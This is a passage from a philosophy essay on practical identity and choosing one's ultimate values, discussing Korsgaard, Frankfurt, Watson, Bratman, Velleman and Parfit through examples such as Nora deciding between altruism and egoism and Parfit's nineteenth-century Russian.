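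Justin White's "Backsliding and Bad Faith" (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2023) discusses a more ordinary kind of failure. Samantha has resolved to stop apologizing when she isn't wrong, but she does it again when an argument gets heated. White separates two parts of what Christine Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself. One part is how Samantha thinks of herself, which has already changed. The other is the self that shapes how she sees situations, and a raised voice still seems to her to call for an apology.

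White thinks her apologies express an identity that she has disowned but not yet lost, and are not mere movements that happen to her, like a muscle spasm. He also thinks her resolution has changed something, since she is now disappointed in herself when she gives in. This distinguishes her from someone who says "that's not who I really am" after every outburst and makes no effort to change. An aspirant may also give up for good reason, if she finds that her aim was naive or not worth the sacrifice.

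White's distinction helps explain how a person can fall short of a standard she may never meet. If Samantha keeps apologizing until she dies, she will still have been failing at something she cared about. But the standard comes from a resolution she has already made, so in her case the earlier self has authority over the later one. Samantha knows exactly what she is trying to do, which makes her more like the smoker than like Jane. When someone only half understands her aim, her resolution can't fully specify what would count as success. It can still give her a reason to keep learning, provided she has also resolved to revise it in light of what she learns.

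## Making oneself an agent by acting

Samantha has a reason to stop apologizing because she now thinks of herself as someone who doesn't apologize unless she is wrong. In *The Sources of Normativity* (lectures 1992, book 1996), Korsgaard argues that all our reasons depend on how we think of ourselves. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she goes further and argues that people make themselves agents by acting on such reasons. On this view, Nora decides who to be whenever she does anything, and her decision about the novel is an unusually large example.

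### Acting on a principle

A frightened giraffe runs. A frightened person can notice that she wants to run and ask whether she should. Korsgaard calls this gap between having a desire and acting on it *reflective distance*, and her argument begins there:

1. Because a person can step back from any of her desires, she needs a reason to act on one.
2. A desire or a fact gives her a reason only in light of some principle of action.
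3. Her principles express her practical identities.
4. If she had no principle, whichever desire was strongest would move her, and the movement would not be her own action.
5. So she makes herself the author of her actions, and therefore an agent, by acting on principles that express who she takes herself to be.

The third step is easiest to see in small cases. *Self to Self* (Velleman, 2020) quotes Korsgaard's observation that from the point of view of Susan's friend, Susan's being in trouble is a reason to act, and that from the point of view of a citizen, a legal requirement is a reason.

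*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the 2009 book, illustrates the fourth step with a political comparison. A Canadian pundit's demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology is only the pundit's, but the same demand from the foreign minister is Canada's, because the country's constitution gives the minister the authority to speak for it. Korsgaard thinks a person also needs a constitution for anything she does to count as the act of the whole person. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, mentions Korsgaard's example of Jeremy, a student who keeps leaving one thing half done to start on another that has caught his attention.

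The critical notice questions whether a person needs a general principle to avoid Jeremy's fate. She might instead commit herself to one particular desire, like the mother in Harry Frankfurt's example who cannot bring herself to give up her child. This seems a fair objection to the fourth step, and it matters for Korsgaard's moral theory, which requires principles that a person could will for everyone. But Nora's two ideal selves both have principles, so her problem would be the same even if Korsgaard were right that a person needs them.

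### How a self can make itself

Korsgaard raises a paradox about the idea that a person constitutes herself. The person seems to have to exist before she can do this, but if she already exists, she has nothing left to constitute. Korsgaard answers that a self is never finished. She compares a person to a giraffe, which stays alive by constantly doing the things that keep it a giraffe. The giraffe doesn't have to be complete, and no longer in need of food, before it can digest anything. A person likewise keeps herself in existence as an agent by acting, and she stops only when she dies.

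One might still ask how she managed to act on principle when she had never done so before. Chappell points out that we usually can't say on what day a child became able to read, either, but we don't conclude that children can't learn to read.

This answers the puzzle about existence but does not resolve the trilemma. A giraffe's nature determines what counts as maintaining it, and it never has to decide whether to remain a giraffe or become a zebra. But Nora could maintain herself as an altruist or as an egoist, and she would be an agent either way.

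Korsgaard also applies her answer to a difficulty much closer to the trilemma. When a person steps back from all her identities to choose among them, the self that is left seems too empty to have a reason for choosing any. Carlsmith, in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, a paper he wrote as an undergraduate, quotes her reply that this comes from "an artificial freezing" of the picture. People are always acting on some identities while they revise others, so nobody is ever empty. Carlsmith accepts this as a description of people but doesn't think it helps someone who is deliberating. A man who asks whether to remain a Christian has to stop taking his Christianity for granted, at least in thought, or he will only be using his Christian beliefs to judge whether to keep them.

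Carlsmith considers three ways in which Korsgaard could explain such a choice:

- **By the identities a person already has.** A young man from an atheist family opens the Bible, is struck by a passage in Matthew, and wonders whether to become a Christian. His existing identity as an atheist commits him to opposing faith, but that is the commitment he has begun to doubt. Callard's complaint about endorsement, that people tend to approve of what they already value, applies here too.
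- **By what she would value with ideal information.** A businessman asks a social worker whether he should care about the poor as she does. She says he would if he knew how they suffered. But he already knows more about poverty than she does, and he wants to know how much it should matter to him.
- **By an act of will that makes the chosen identity valuable.** Nobody could then say, before choosing, that it is better to be an artist than a professional nose-picker.

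Someone who relies on her existing identities is applying a standard she already has, as in premise 3 of the trilemma. Someone who chooses an identity because choosing it will make it valuable is reasoning in a circle, as in premise 4, and someone who chooses it for no reason is picking. Nobody is ever without an identity, so the young man will still be an atheist of some sort while he makes up his mind, but he has the same three options.

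### The identity nobody can drop

Korsgaard does think that one identity lies beyond choice. A person can stop being a teacher, a patriot or a Christian, but she can't stop valuing herself as a human being, by which Korsgaard means a reflective animal who needs reasons in order to act. Her argument follows the demand for reasons back until it can go no further:

1. A reflective person cannot act without reasons.
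2. Her reasons come from her practical identities.
3. She can question and give up any particular identity, but if she gave them all up, she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. So she has a reason to hold on to some identity or other.
5. None of her particular identities could be the source of this reason, because it is a reason to have such identities at all. It comes from her being human.
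6. It can be a reason for her only if being human is itself an identity under which she values herself.
7. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

Korsgaard adds that her humanity is the same as everybody else's, so in valuing her own she commits herself to valuing theirs.

Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, collects several objections to this argument. Andrea Sangiovanni argues that even if valuing something means endorsing it on reflection, it doesn't follow that the capacity for endorsement is valuable. Rae Langton makes a similar point: whatever creates good things need not be good itself, just as people who paint things blue need not be blue, and chicken manure produces good roses. These objections apply to the sixth step. A woman who values her garden must be able to value things, but she need not value this ability,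 let alone value it more than the garden.

Korsgaard could reply that the woman does treat her ability as important, because she takes the fact that the garden matters to her as a reason to look after it. This is plausible for a hobby, but less so for a social worker, who thinks the poor would matter just as much if she had never taken an interest in them.

Erkan tries to save the view by adapting Langton's suggestion that a person's value could be intrinsic to her even though she confers it on herself, because she is both the giver and the recipient. He adds that people come to share values by recognizing one another as agents with projects and commitments. He accepts that nothing would be valuable for a woman so depressed that she valued nothing, including herself, and that a society made up entirely of such people would have no values. But most of the woman's friends would say that she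 was wrong about her own worth. If Erkan's reconstruction succeeds, it shows that there is value in Nora's choosing for herself, but she would be doing that whichever ideal she chose.

### Why be an agent?

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch asks why anyone should care about what agents must do. He imagines a person who accepts everything Korsgaard claims about agency but is content to be a *shmagent*, someone who does things much like actions but lacks the aims agents must have. If trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, this gives a person a reason to try only if he has some reason to play. According to Erkan, Paul Guyer also asks why we should care about being agents if the only reason to do something is that agents have to do it.

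The usual reply is that people can't quit agency the way they can quit chess. According to the critical notice, Korsgaard holds that we have no choice but to act, since choosing not to act is itself an action. The shmagent also seems to be looking for a reason, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid an activity doesn't give a person a reason to care about its aims. A prisoner forced to play chess every day, for example, may not care whether he wins.

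Korsgaard's own account of bad action makes her reply harder to defend. She explains how people can act irrationally by saying that actions, like houses, can be defective. A house with a leaking roof falls short of what a house should be, but it is still a house. The shmagent could therefore admit that he can't help acting and say that he will do it badly. That he can't avoid being some sort of agent doesn't show that he should want to be a good one, just as a man who has to live in a house may not mind a few leaks.

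Nora isn't tempted to become a shmagent, and neither of her ideal selves is one. Even a complete answer to Enoch would show only that she has to take the requirements of agency seriously, and she could meet them as an altruist or as an egoist.

### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen objects that if a person makes her own laws, she can also repeal them, and an obligation she can cancel whenever she likes hardly binds her. Korsgaard replies that the law binds her until she changes it, and that she needs a reason to change it, because someone who changed her mind with every new impulse would not have a mind at all.

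In "Willing the Law" (2004), reprinted in *Self to Self*, Velleman finds this insufficient on its own. If people create reasons by adopting principles, someone who wants to drop a commitment can adopt a principle that supplies a reason to drop it. He thinks people do something like this when they let themselves overeat because it is Tuesday, but that they have found only an excuse, which doesn't guide anyone towards one action rather than another.

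He finds a better defence elsewhere in Korsgaard's text. When a person acts, she has to work with the desires and identities she already has. She can change them, but this takes time. So if Nora declares herself an egoist on the morning a donation falls due, she doesn't escape the demands of her altruism. She still has the altruist's concerns, and they still give her reasons.

Unfortunately, the same holds for bad identities. Cohen's Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour that sometimes requires him to do terrible things. Korsgaard thinks his obligations are real, not merely felt, because on her view a person's endorsement gives an obligation its force, and the Mafioso endorses his code. But she also thinks he would give up his way of life if he reflected for long enough, because he would discover that the code matters to him only because he values his own humanity, and that valuing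 it commits him to valuing the humanity of his victims.

Velleman argues that this concedes a great deal. In Kant's theory, a killer has to will a principle of killing each time he kills, and he can't consistently will it for everyone. Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago, so he doesn't need to will it again, and nothing in the theory makes it irrational for him to shoot. When he does, he may be doing what he has most reason to do. Velleman thinks the killing is still immoral, since morality requires people to act only on reasons that they could rationally have. But the man is irrational because he is someone with such reasons. Velleman compares him to a person who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. Such a person may weigh the resulting reasons perfectly and still be irrational to keep both goals.

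Other people could gradually reason the Mafioso into a position from which he can see what is wrong with his life, or he could suddenly drop the gun and walk away. Velleman calls walking away "an irrational leap to a greater rationality". He thinks it would not be rational on the balance of the Mafioso's reasons at that moment, because most of them come from his loyalty to the mob. To do it, the Mafioso would have to set aside his identity as a mobster and pretend, for a while, that he was only a human being deciding what to become.

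A person can escape a demand by changing her identity, but she can't change it just by saying so, and if she changes it suddenly she acts against most of her reasons. The Mafioso's humanity gives him a reason to leap, so his leap isn't a case of picking. But he valued his humanity before he leapt, so he is applying a standard he already had, and Korsgaard would say that he could never have chosen to be without it. Nora could try the same experiment by pretending for an afternoon that she is neither an altruist nor an egoist. Whether this would help her depends on how much a person can learn from her humanity alone.

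### Two permissible lives

Korsgaard thinks Nora could learn that she cannot rationally choose some kinds of egoism. Like the Mafioso, an egoist who treats other people as mere tools values her own humanity but disregards theirs. If the argument works, Nora has a reason not to become such an egoist that doesn't depend on which ideal self she trusts. Guyer objects that the argument works only if we assume from the start that a rational agent is moral. A person who confers value on her own ends might see no reason to respect the ends on which other people confer value.

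Even if Korsgaard is right, Nora would still have to choose between becoming a more considerate egoist and becoming an altruist, since both could value humanity. The egoist would keep her promises, harm nobody and pull a drowning child out of a pond, but would otherwise devote herself to her own projects, while the altruist would give away most of what she has.

O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, thinks this shows a general weakness in the idea that people are the source of the laws they live under. If a norm guides a person in making her laws, she may have made that norm too, but at some point she must rely on one she didn't make. If no norm guides her, her laws are arbitrary. Bertea (2023), in *Is the autonomy of the will a paradoxical idea?*, traces the difficulty to the word "autonomy", which joins the Greek for "self" and "law". A rule is hardly a law if a person can repeal it at will,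 but it doesn't seem to be her own if she can't.

O'Shea grants that Korsgaard explains why a person has to make laws for herself, since she couldn't act without them, but he doesn't think Korsgaard explains how to decide which laws to make. In his view, the account combines a strict moral law with an arbitrary will, because once a person has satisfied that law, whatever she happens to endorse has final authority. The arbitrariness is harmless when she is deciding whether to read W. G. Sebald or Iris Murdoch, but more serious when she asks whether she is the sort of person she ought to be.

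Korsgaard might answer that identities like being a student of German or a hip-hop fan need no deeper justification, as long as they are morally permissible and fit with the rest of a person's life. O'Shea replies that most of our self-criticism concerns identities of this kind. He adds that Korsgaard isn't entitled to stop there, because she complains that realists stop asking for reasons too soon and demands an answer after which it would be impossible, unnecessary or incoherent to ask "why?" again. Nora can still coherently ask why she should be an altruist rather than a considerate egoist.

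Bertea tries to resolve the paradox by locating the basic norms in the capacities that make someone an agent. These norms are her own because she could not act without those capacities, and she can't repeal them because nobody chooses what agency involves. The norms can therefore be both her own and binding on her, if we accept the underlying theory of agency, which Bertea doesn't try to defend independently. But every agent has these capacities, so the norms that follow from them will be the same for both of Nora's ideal selves. O'Shea prefers to say that we don't make laws at all, but make independent laws our own by understanding why they have authority, a reply that isn't open to an idealizing subjectivist.

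The ideal of unity gives Nora some guidance, but it doesn't decide the matter. If she goes on giving money away resentfully while envying people who don't, Korsgaard would say that she should resolve the conflict, but Nora could resolve it in either direction. Chappell also notes that Bernard Williams and Martha Nussbaum think it is sometimes rational to remain conflicted. Nora could instead choose the ideal that requires her to revise fewer of her present identities, but Horne's doubts about closeness would apply.

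The same difficulty arises in Chappell's discussion of the painter Gauguin, who left his family to work in Tahiti. Chappell suggests that for Korsgaard, what Gauguin should do depends on which Gauguin he decides is the real one, the man who made a marriage vow or the man who thinks the vow expressed a misunderstanding of himself, provided that "he gets the decision right". If there is a right decision, Gauguin needs some standard besides unity to find it, because he could build a unified life around either answer. If there isn't, he must choose without a right answer to guide him, like Sartre's student. Chappell suspects that Korsgaard's argument is at least as much existentialist as Kantian.

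Carlsmith's early paper ends by suggesting that Korsgaard should allow people less freedom. A wife may try to renounce her loyalty to her husband, or a citizen her loyalty to her country, and find that she still sees reasons there. If some identities had this hold on a person, she would not be empty when she stepped back from the others. If altruism had this hold on Nora, she might imagine the egoist's life in detail and still be unable to take it up.

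## Governing oneself by policies and by what one cannot help caring about

If Nora can't bring herself to live as an egoist, her inability might reflect what she stands for, or it might only be an obstacle, like a fear of flying that keeps someone from a holiday she wants. Philosophers of *self-governance* try to explain the difference. A person governs herself when her actions are directed by attitudes that reflect what she stands for, and not merely by forces within her. Nora's attitudes favour different ideal selves, so we need to know which of them reflect what she stands for when she chooses.

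### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), started much of this discussion. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a *first-order* desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a *second-order* desire. He defines a person's *will* as the desire that moves her to act. She has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it.

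Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt thinks that when this man gives in, he can truly say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. Although he can't abstain, he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. The third addict is a *wanton*, who doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to want it. Sripada (2017) observes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the first two cases are unusual because they separate control from self-expression. Neither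 man controls what he does, but only the willing addict's action expresses who he is.

Nora could use this account to disown some of her motives. If she is curious about the novel but doesn't want her curiosity to move her, she need not defer to the self it would lead her to become, just as the unwilling addict need not defer to his craving. But she also wants to be someone who never hides from an argument. Frankfurt says that a person with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires risks having no second-order volition at all, and becoming a helpless bystander to whatever moves her.

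In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson objects that a higher-order desire is only another desire. If the unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving, we still need to know why that desire should decide whether he sides with the craving or against it. He might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his first-order desires. Frankfurt hoped to explain identification with a desire by appealing to higher-order desires, but Watson thinks a higher-order desire has authority only if the person already identifies with it.

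Watson also asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to be content. These citizens might have second-order volitions and always act on them. Nora would be in the same position after reading her own novel, since she would want self-interest to move her and it would.

Watson's alternative is to distinguish what people value from what they desire. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no good at all in doing it, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. An aversion that comes from conscience can be just as separate from a person's values. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it when he sees no reason to stay married. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making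 up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

Watson's account explains better than counting levels of desire why the mother's urge doesn't represent her standpoint. It helps Nora less, because her cool judgment favours both generosity and facing arguments, and the egoist would be cool and honest too. Watson concedes that his account, like Frankfurt's, has trouble with cases of brainwashing. He later accepted, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that a person can also wholly embrace something she doesn't judge best, perhaps because it is thrilling. If so, her value judgments don't always represent her standpoint.

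### Wholeheartedness

From the start, Frankfurt had an answer to the threat of endless levels of desire. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A woman who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by her desire to work doesn't have to ask whether she wants to want this. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared such a person to someone who stops checking a sum because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone is confident of it, whereas Nora's confidence in altruism might show only that she is stubborn.

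Frankfurt came to put more weight on *wholeheartedness*, which is being fully resolved about which side of an inner conflict one is on. A wholehearted person may still have desires that oppose her resolution, but she has no wish to change sides. This seems a good description of someone who has made up her mind, but it could easily mislead Nora if she used it to choose an ideal. She now gives her money away with some resentment, while the egoist enjoys her holidays without a qualm. If Nora judged by wholeheartedness alone, she might choose the egoist's ideal because the egoist has fewer doubts.

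In "Identification and Identity", Velleman doubts that wholeheartedness is healthy. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but told Freud that his thoughts of harm to his father were entirely foreign to him. Freud concluded that the man became ill from repressing his hatred, rather than from the hatred itself, because repression kept it from mixing with his love and softening. Velleman points out that Frankfurt's treatment for ambivalence, casting out one of the conflicting desires, is uncomfortably like this repression.

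Frankfurt recommends rejecting a desire consciously, not hiding it from oneself. Velleman recognizes the difference but thinks the Rat Man needed to accept that he was ambivalent. He suspects that people are drawn to wholeheartedness because mixed feelings frighten them. This gives Nora a good reason to admit that her envy of the egoist is her own, but not to act on it. She can be resolved about what to do without pretending that the feeling belongs to somebody else.

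### Ideals that a person finds she has

Frankfurt also thought that people discover some of their ideals instead of choosing them. In "On the Necessity of Ideals", he describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that giving up her child for adoption would be best, but when the moment comes she can't do it. Unlike the unwilling addict, who also can't do what he has decided to do but wishes he could, the mother endorses her inability.

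The mother can't bring herself to give the child away, and she can't help endorsing the concern that prevents her. Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity*. She couldn't even seriously try to become willing to do it. Such limits are contingent, since another mother might lack them, but Frankfurt thinks they make up the essential nature of a particular person's will.

He argues that people need limits of this kind in order to choose at all. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

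1. To choose on some basis, a person must already care about some things more than others.
2. If her will had no limits, everything she cared about would itself be open to choice.
3. She would then need a basis for choosing what to care about, and anything she appealed to would be open to choice as well.
4. So she would have no basis for choosing, and could only follow her impulses.

This is close to the trilemma, but Frankfurt doesn't find the conclusion discouraging. If Nora's altruism is a volitional necessity, she already has her ultimate standard and has lost nothing by not choosing it. She would have been less able to direct her life if she had been free to choose everything.

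The argument seems to show that a person needs some fixed points whenever she deliberates, but not that any of them must be permanent. Neurath's sailors can eventually replace every plank, as long as they don't do it all at once. Nora could rely on her altruism to decide whether to change careers, and years later reconsider her altruism in light of other concerns.

Volitional necessities can also be bad. Velleman mentions fundamentalist Christian students who felt that a class on same-sex marriage threatened their identities. Perhaps they couldn't condone homosexuality, or even wish that they could. On Frankfurt's view, a person who goes against such a concern suffers "drastic psychic injuries", and in a sense the person she was no longer exists. His example is Agamemnon, who had to betray either his daughter or his army. Frankfurt's view would seem to give the students a reason of self-preservation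 not to change their minds.

Velleman replies that Agamemnon went on existing until his wife murdered him. The students' doctrines are essential to how they think of themselves, not to their existence. If they gave up these doctrines, they would have to revise most of what they believe about themselves, and for a time they might say that they no longer knew who they were. He thinks this justifies some resistance, but much less than a threat to their survival would. Nora could likewise reasonably hesitate to read a book that would disorient her, though the disorientation would pass.

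He adds that acting from one's deepest concerns isn't the same as governing oneself. Some people laugh at what they think they should find funny and feign concern for what others expect them to care about. They are inauthentic, but if anything they have too much self-control.

### Policies about what to count as a reason

In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), Michael Bratman argues that some attitudes represent a person's own standpoint because of the role they play in her life, and that these include *self-governing policies*. A policy is an intention that covers many occasions, such as an intention to exercise every morning. A self-governing policy is about how to deliberate. For example, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge, even when it is strong.

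Bratman gives a different answer to Watson's question about authority. People lead their lives over time partly by making plans, remembering them and carrying them out. Policies about what to count as a reason help hold a life together by leading a person to deliberate in similar ways from year to year. A craving may be stronger than a policy on a given evening, but it doesn't usually give a life this continuity. Bratman also requires the person to be satisfied with the policy, meaning that her other self-governing policies don't challenge it.

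Such a policy can settle a choice that value judgments leave open. Suppose Leila is a journalist with two young children, and her editor often offers her assignments abroad. She values both reporting on wars and being at home in the evenings, and she can't say that either matters more. She admires colleagues who have decided each way. If she considered each offer separately, she might accept one in March, decline one in April and accept another in May, and neither her editor nor her children could rely on her. So she adopts a policy of giving evenings at home more weight than foreign reporting until her younger child is ten. When her editor offers her a month in Beirut, she still thinks the work would be worth doing, but she declines because her policy gives more weight to the evenings she would miss.

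Bratman can say that Leila's policy settles what she will treat as a reason, without claiming that it gives her a new one. The policy differs from a commitment in Chang's sense, which creates reasons. It also isn't a judgment that family life is better, so Leila needn't think her colleagues are making a mistake.

Leila had a good reason to adopt some policy, but perhaps none to adopt this one instead of its opposite. In that respect she resembles the shopper who always takes the left-hand can. But the shopper's policy changes nothing else, while Leila's leads her children to depend on her and her editor to offer her different work. After a year she has reasons to continue that she didn't have when she began. The premise that a rational choice requires a reason for one option over the others still counts against her first decision, but much less against how she now lives.

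Whether she may revise the policy depends on why she wants to. If she learns that her children thrive in their grandfather's care, she should reconsider. If nothing has changed except that Beirut sounds exciting tonight, she has less reason to. In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998), Bratman suggests that a person facing temptation should consider whether she would later be glad to have kept to her plan and would regret having abandoned it. If so, it can be rational to keep to the plan even though she now prefers not to.

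Leila could also switch without having learned anything and without being tempted, since her values never favoured the policy over its opposite. Bratman has argued that people who govern themselves over time have a reason not to shuffle back and forth like this. That seems right for someone who cares about leading a connected life, but the reason then depends on something she cares about.

The question about regret works well for a smoker or a dieter, whose values stay the same. It can't help Nora choose, because either choice would lead her to approve of having made it. Organizing a life also doesn't make a policy good, since a cult may organize its members' lives more thoroughly than Leila organizes hers.

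### Acting as the person one wishes to be

Leila can use a policy to weigh the concerns she has, but people also admire concerns that they hardly have yet. In "Motivation by Ideal", Velleman describes a colleague, an expert on rational choice, who couldn't find a rational way to stop smoking. The next cigarette always seemed worth it, since he could quit after it as easily as before it. He finally stopped by no longer thinking of himself as a smoker, although he was still addicted.

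Velleman's explanation is that the man pretended to be a non-smoker and got carried away. A smoker who refuses a cigarette has to face withdrawal, and can easily imagine giving in. A non-smoker who doesn't light up is doing what he always does, and if his hands shake, he can ignore the shaking as an irritation. On this account, an *ideal* is an image that a person can get carried away with acting out, either of somebody else or of himself as he is not yet.

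Suppose Nora admires a generous friend and gives money away in order to resemble her. She is then motivated by a wish to be like her friend rather than by generosity, so in one sense she has already failed. Velleman thinks she would do better to imagine being generous and act the part, drawing on whatever tenderness she has. In time her generosity might become real.

The pretence has to draw on motives the person already has. When Velleman practised Tae Kwon Do with his wife, he had no wish to hurt her, but his own aggression gave force to his kicks. Students with little aggression only tapped their opponents, even when they imagined that they were under attack. Even fierce students stopped as soon as they drew blood, because motives they had put out of mind still restrained them.

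The smoker was irrational in one way, because he ignored cravings that were relevant to what he should do next. But Velleman thinks he had good reason to begin the pretence, which left him with fewer conflicts and so made him more rational. His strongest motives weren't leading him toward his ideal self, but the many reasons he already had to want to quit could still give him a standard for choosing it. Nora may have enough tenderness to play the loving altruist and enough self-interest to play the egoist, and she could get carried away with either role.

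### Whether an ideal can be mistaken

In *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, Buss (2022) argues that people hold their ideals open to criticism. Having an ideal partly means assuming that it really is a good way to be, so a person can always ask whether it is. If a woman's idea of a good mother implies that she should let her daughter wear pyjamas to school, she can wonder whether a good mother would do that.

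Velleman argued elsewhere that "the good" is too empty to be what people aim at, just as hunters can't pursue "the quarry" until they have decided what it is. Buss replies that if they have decided to hunt for mushrooms, it makes no sense to ask whether the quarry might really be foxes. But if they want the *best* mushrooms, they can ask whether each one qualifies and whether hunting for mushrooms is worth the trouble. She thinks personal ideals are likewise provisional stand-ins for whatever is really worth being.

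People revise their ideals by comparing them with other things they take to be reasons. If an ideal seems to require someone to refuse a beggar, but she is convinced that she should give him money, she may conclude that she has misunderstood the ideal. She is also under pressure to make her ideals fit together, since she has only one life to pursue them in. Buss admits that she can't fully explain why this process counts as learning and not just as change.

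She also describes a *normative fetishist*, who wants to do whatever she has sufficient reason to do, but to whom nothing in particular seems to matter. If her wife is drowning, she has to consult a principle to discover that this is a reason to help. Nora would be somewhat like her if she obeyed her ideal self only because it was ideal and saw no appeal in anything it recommended.

An idealizing subjectivist can agree with much of this but must explain what Nora is asking when she asks whether altruism is *really* a good way to be. If she is asking what her ideal self would say, she still needs to know which ideal self to consult.

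### Rejecting the self her motives lead to

Suppose Nora's present motives would make her an egoist if she left them unchecked. She is curious, she is tired of giving, and she hates to avoid an argument. Does she have to accept becoming one?

On Watson's view, she can reject that self if she is drawn to it only by desires, however strong, and her considered judgment is against the egoist's life. But her respect for argument is one of her values, so she can't dismiss it as she might a craving. Volitional necessity would protect her only if she couldn't take the steps that lead to egoism. She might find it unthinkable to abandon strangers but easy to read a novel that could make abandoning them thinkable.

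Bratman's view gives her more freedom. If her value judgments leave the matter open, she can adopt a policy of giving no weight to what she would think after reading the book. The policy would represent where she stands if it came to organize her life and her other policies didn't conflict with it. She could strengthen the concern it protects by acting as she imagines a loving altruist would. She could instead have adopted a policy of following arguments wherever they lead. At the start, she has no reason to prefer either policy unless her altruism favours one.

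On Buss's account, Nora could be wrong to reject the egoist, so she should be willing to reconsider. She would normally do this by listening to the best case for the other side. Here the best case is the novel, and if she reads it, she will be an egoist by the time she reviews the policy.

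## Whether the one who chooses is the one who will live by the choice

If Nora reads the novel, an egoist will review the policy she adopted as an altruist. Ullmann-Margalit wondered whether the person before such a change is the same as the person after it. If not, Nora can hardly be choosing a standard for herself.

People mean at least two things by "the same person". Suppose Nora becomes an egoist after finishing the novel. The egoist remembers buying it, answers to Nora's name and still owes Nora's dentist money. She is plainly the same individual. But when she cancels her donations, an old friend may say that she isn't the same person any more. The friend means that Nora has lost the commitments that defined her, not that someone else has replaced her.

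Velleman thinks philosophers often confuse these two kinds of identity. He compares a person's self-image to a photograph in an album with "This is me" written on the back. The photograph shows what kind of person she is. It may stop making sense to her in a crisis, but nobody doubts that she is the same individual. On this view, Nora would survive the novel as the same individual. But some philosophers think that being the same individual matters less than we suppose.

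### The nineteenth-century Russian

One of them is the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares a person to a nation in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Once we know how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and institutions, we have nothing left to discover about whether the nation survived. Similarly, he thinks a person's survival just consists in certain relations between earlier and later parts of a life. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. An old woman may remember nothing of a certain day at school, but she has continuity of memory with it if on every day since then she remembered the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years.

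When the psychological connections between a person's past and present have weakened a lot, Parfit thinks we can sensibly speak of an earlier or later self. His main example, which reappears in a longer discussion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them she is to think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

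Here is an argument that she should side with the young man:

1. The wife made her promise to the young man.
2. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it.
3. The young man's ideals were essential to him, so he ceased to exist when they faded.
4. The middle-aged man is a later self, who did not receive the promise.
5. So he can't release her, and the promise still binds her.

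The argument for the older man starts from the same promise:

1. The wife made her promise to her husband.
2. A person of sound mind can release someone from any promise she has made him, even a promise to ignore his later wishes.
3. The middle-aged man is her husband, and he is of sound mind.
4. So he can release her, and he has.
5. So the promise no longer prevents her from revoking the document.

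Parfit illustrates the older man's second premise with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order not to. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife also can't treat her husband like a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, but we are to suppose that the husband is thinking clearly.

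The two arguments therefore rely on different views of identity. In the young man's, his defining commitments determine who received the promise, while in the older man's, being the same individual is enough. Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly believe that her husband can't release her. He points out in the earlier paper that she can't simply choose to believe that the young man she married has gone, which helps answer the worry that people would invent new selves whenever they wanted to escape a debt. But a woman whose husband becomes cruel may sincerely feel that the man she married has gone, and nobody thinks her husband has died.

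Connectedness comes in degrees, which also makes it hard to apply to an all-or-nothing question. Parfit imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. He may deserve little or no punishment, because so little connects him to the man he was then. Punishments can be smaller or larger, but the older Russian either can release his wife from her promise or can't. If he were only half the same person as the young man she made the promise to, perhaps she should give the peasants half the land, which neither the younger nor the older man wanted. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit envisages, and that his world might be much harder to live in than he allows.

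Parfit notes that a person can ask for a promise on behalf of all his later selves, but it is less clear that he can make one on their behalf, since he can plausibly bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has signed away an estate that someone else was going to inherit. The more the two differ, the less power the older man has to release his wife from her promise, but the less right the young man has to give away the land.

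Neither argument depends on whether the land should go to the peasants. The young man's argument would work just as well if he had been a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let the peasants have it, and had become a socialist in middle age. Before reading the novel, Nora could likewise make her sister promise to keep sending Nora's donations afterwards, whatever Nora then said. Deciding whether the egoist she became could release her sister from that promise wouldn't settle whether altruism or egoism should be Nora's ultimate standard.

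### Whether an ideal self has to be the same person

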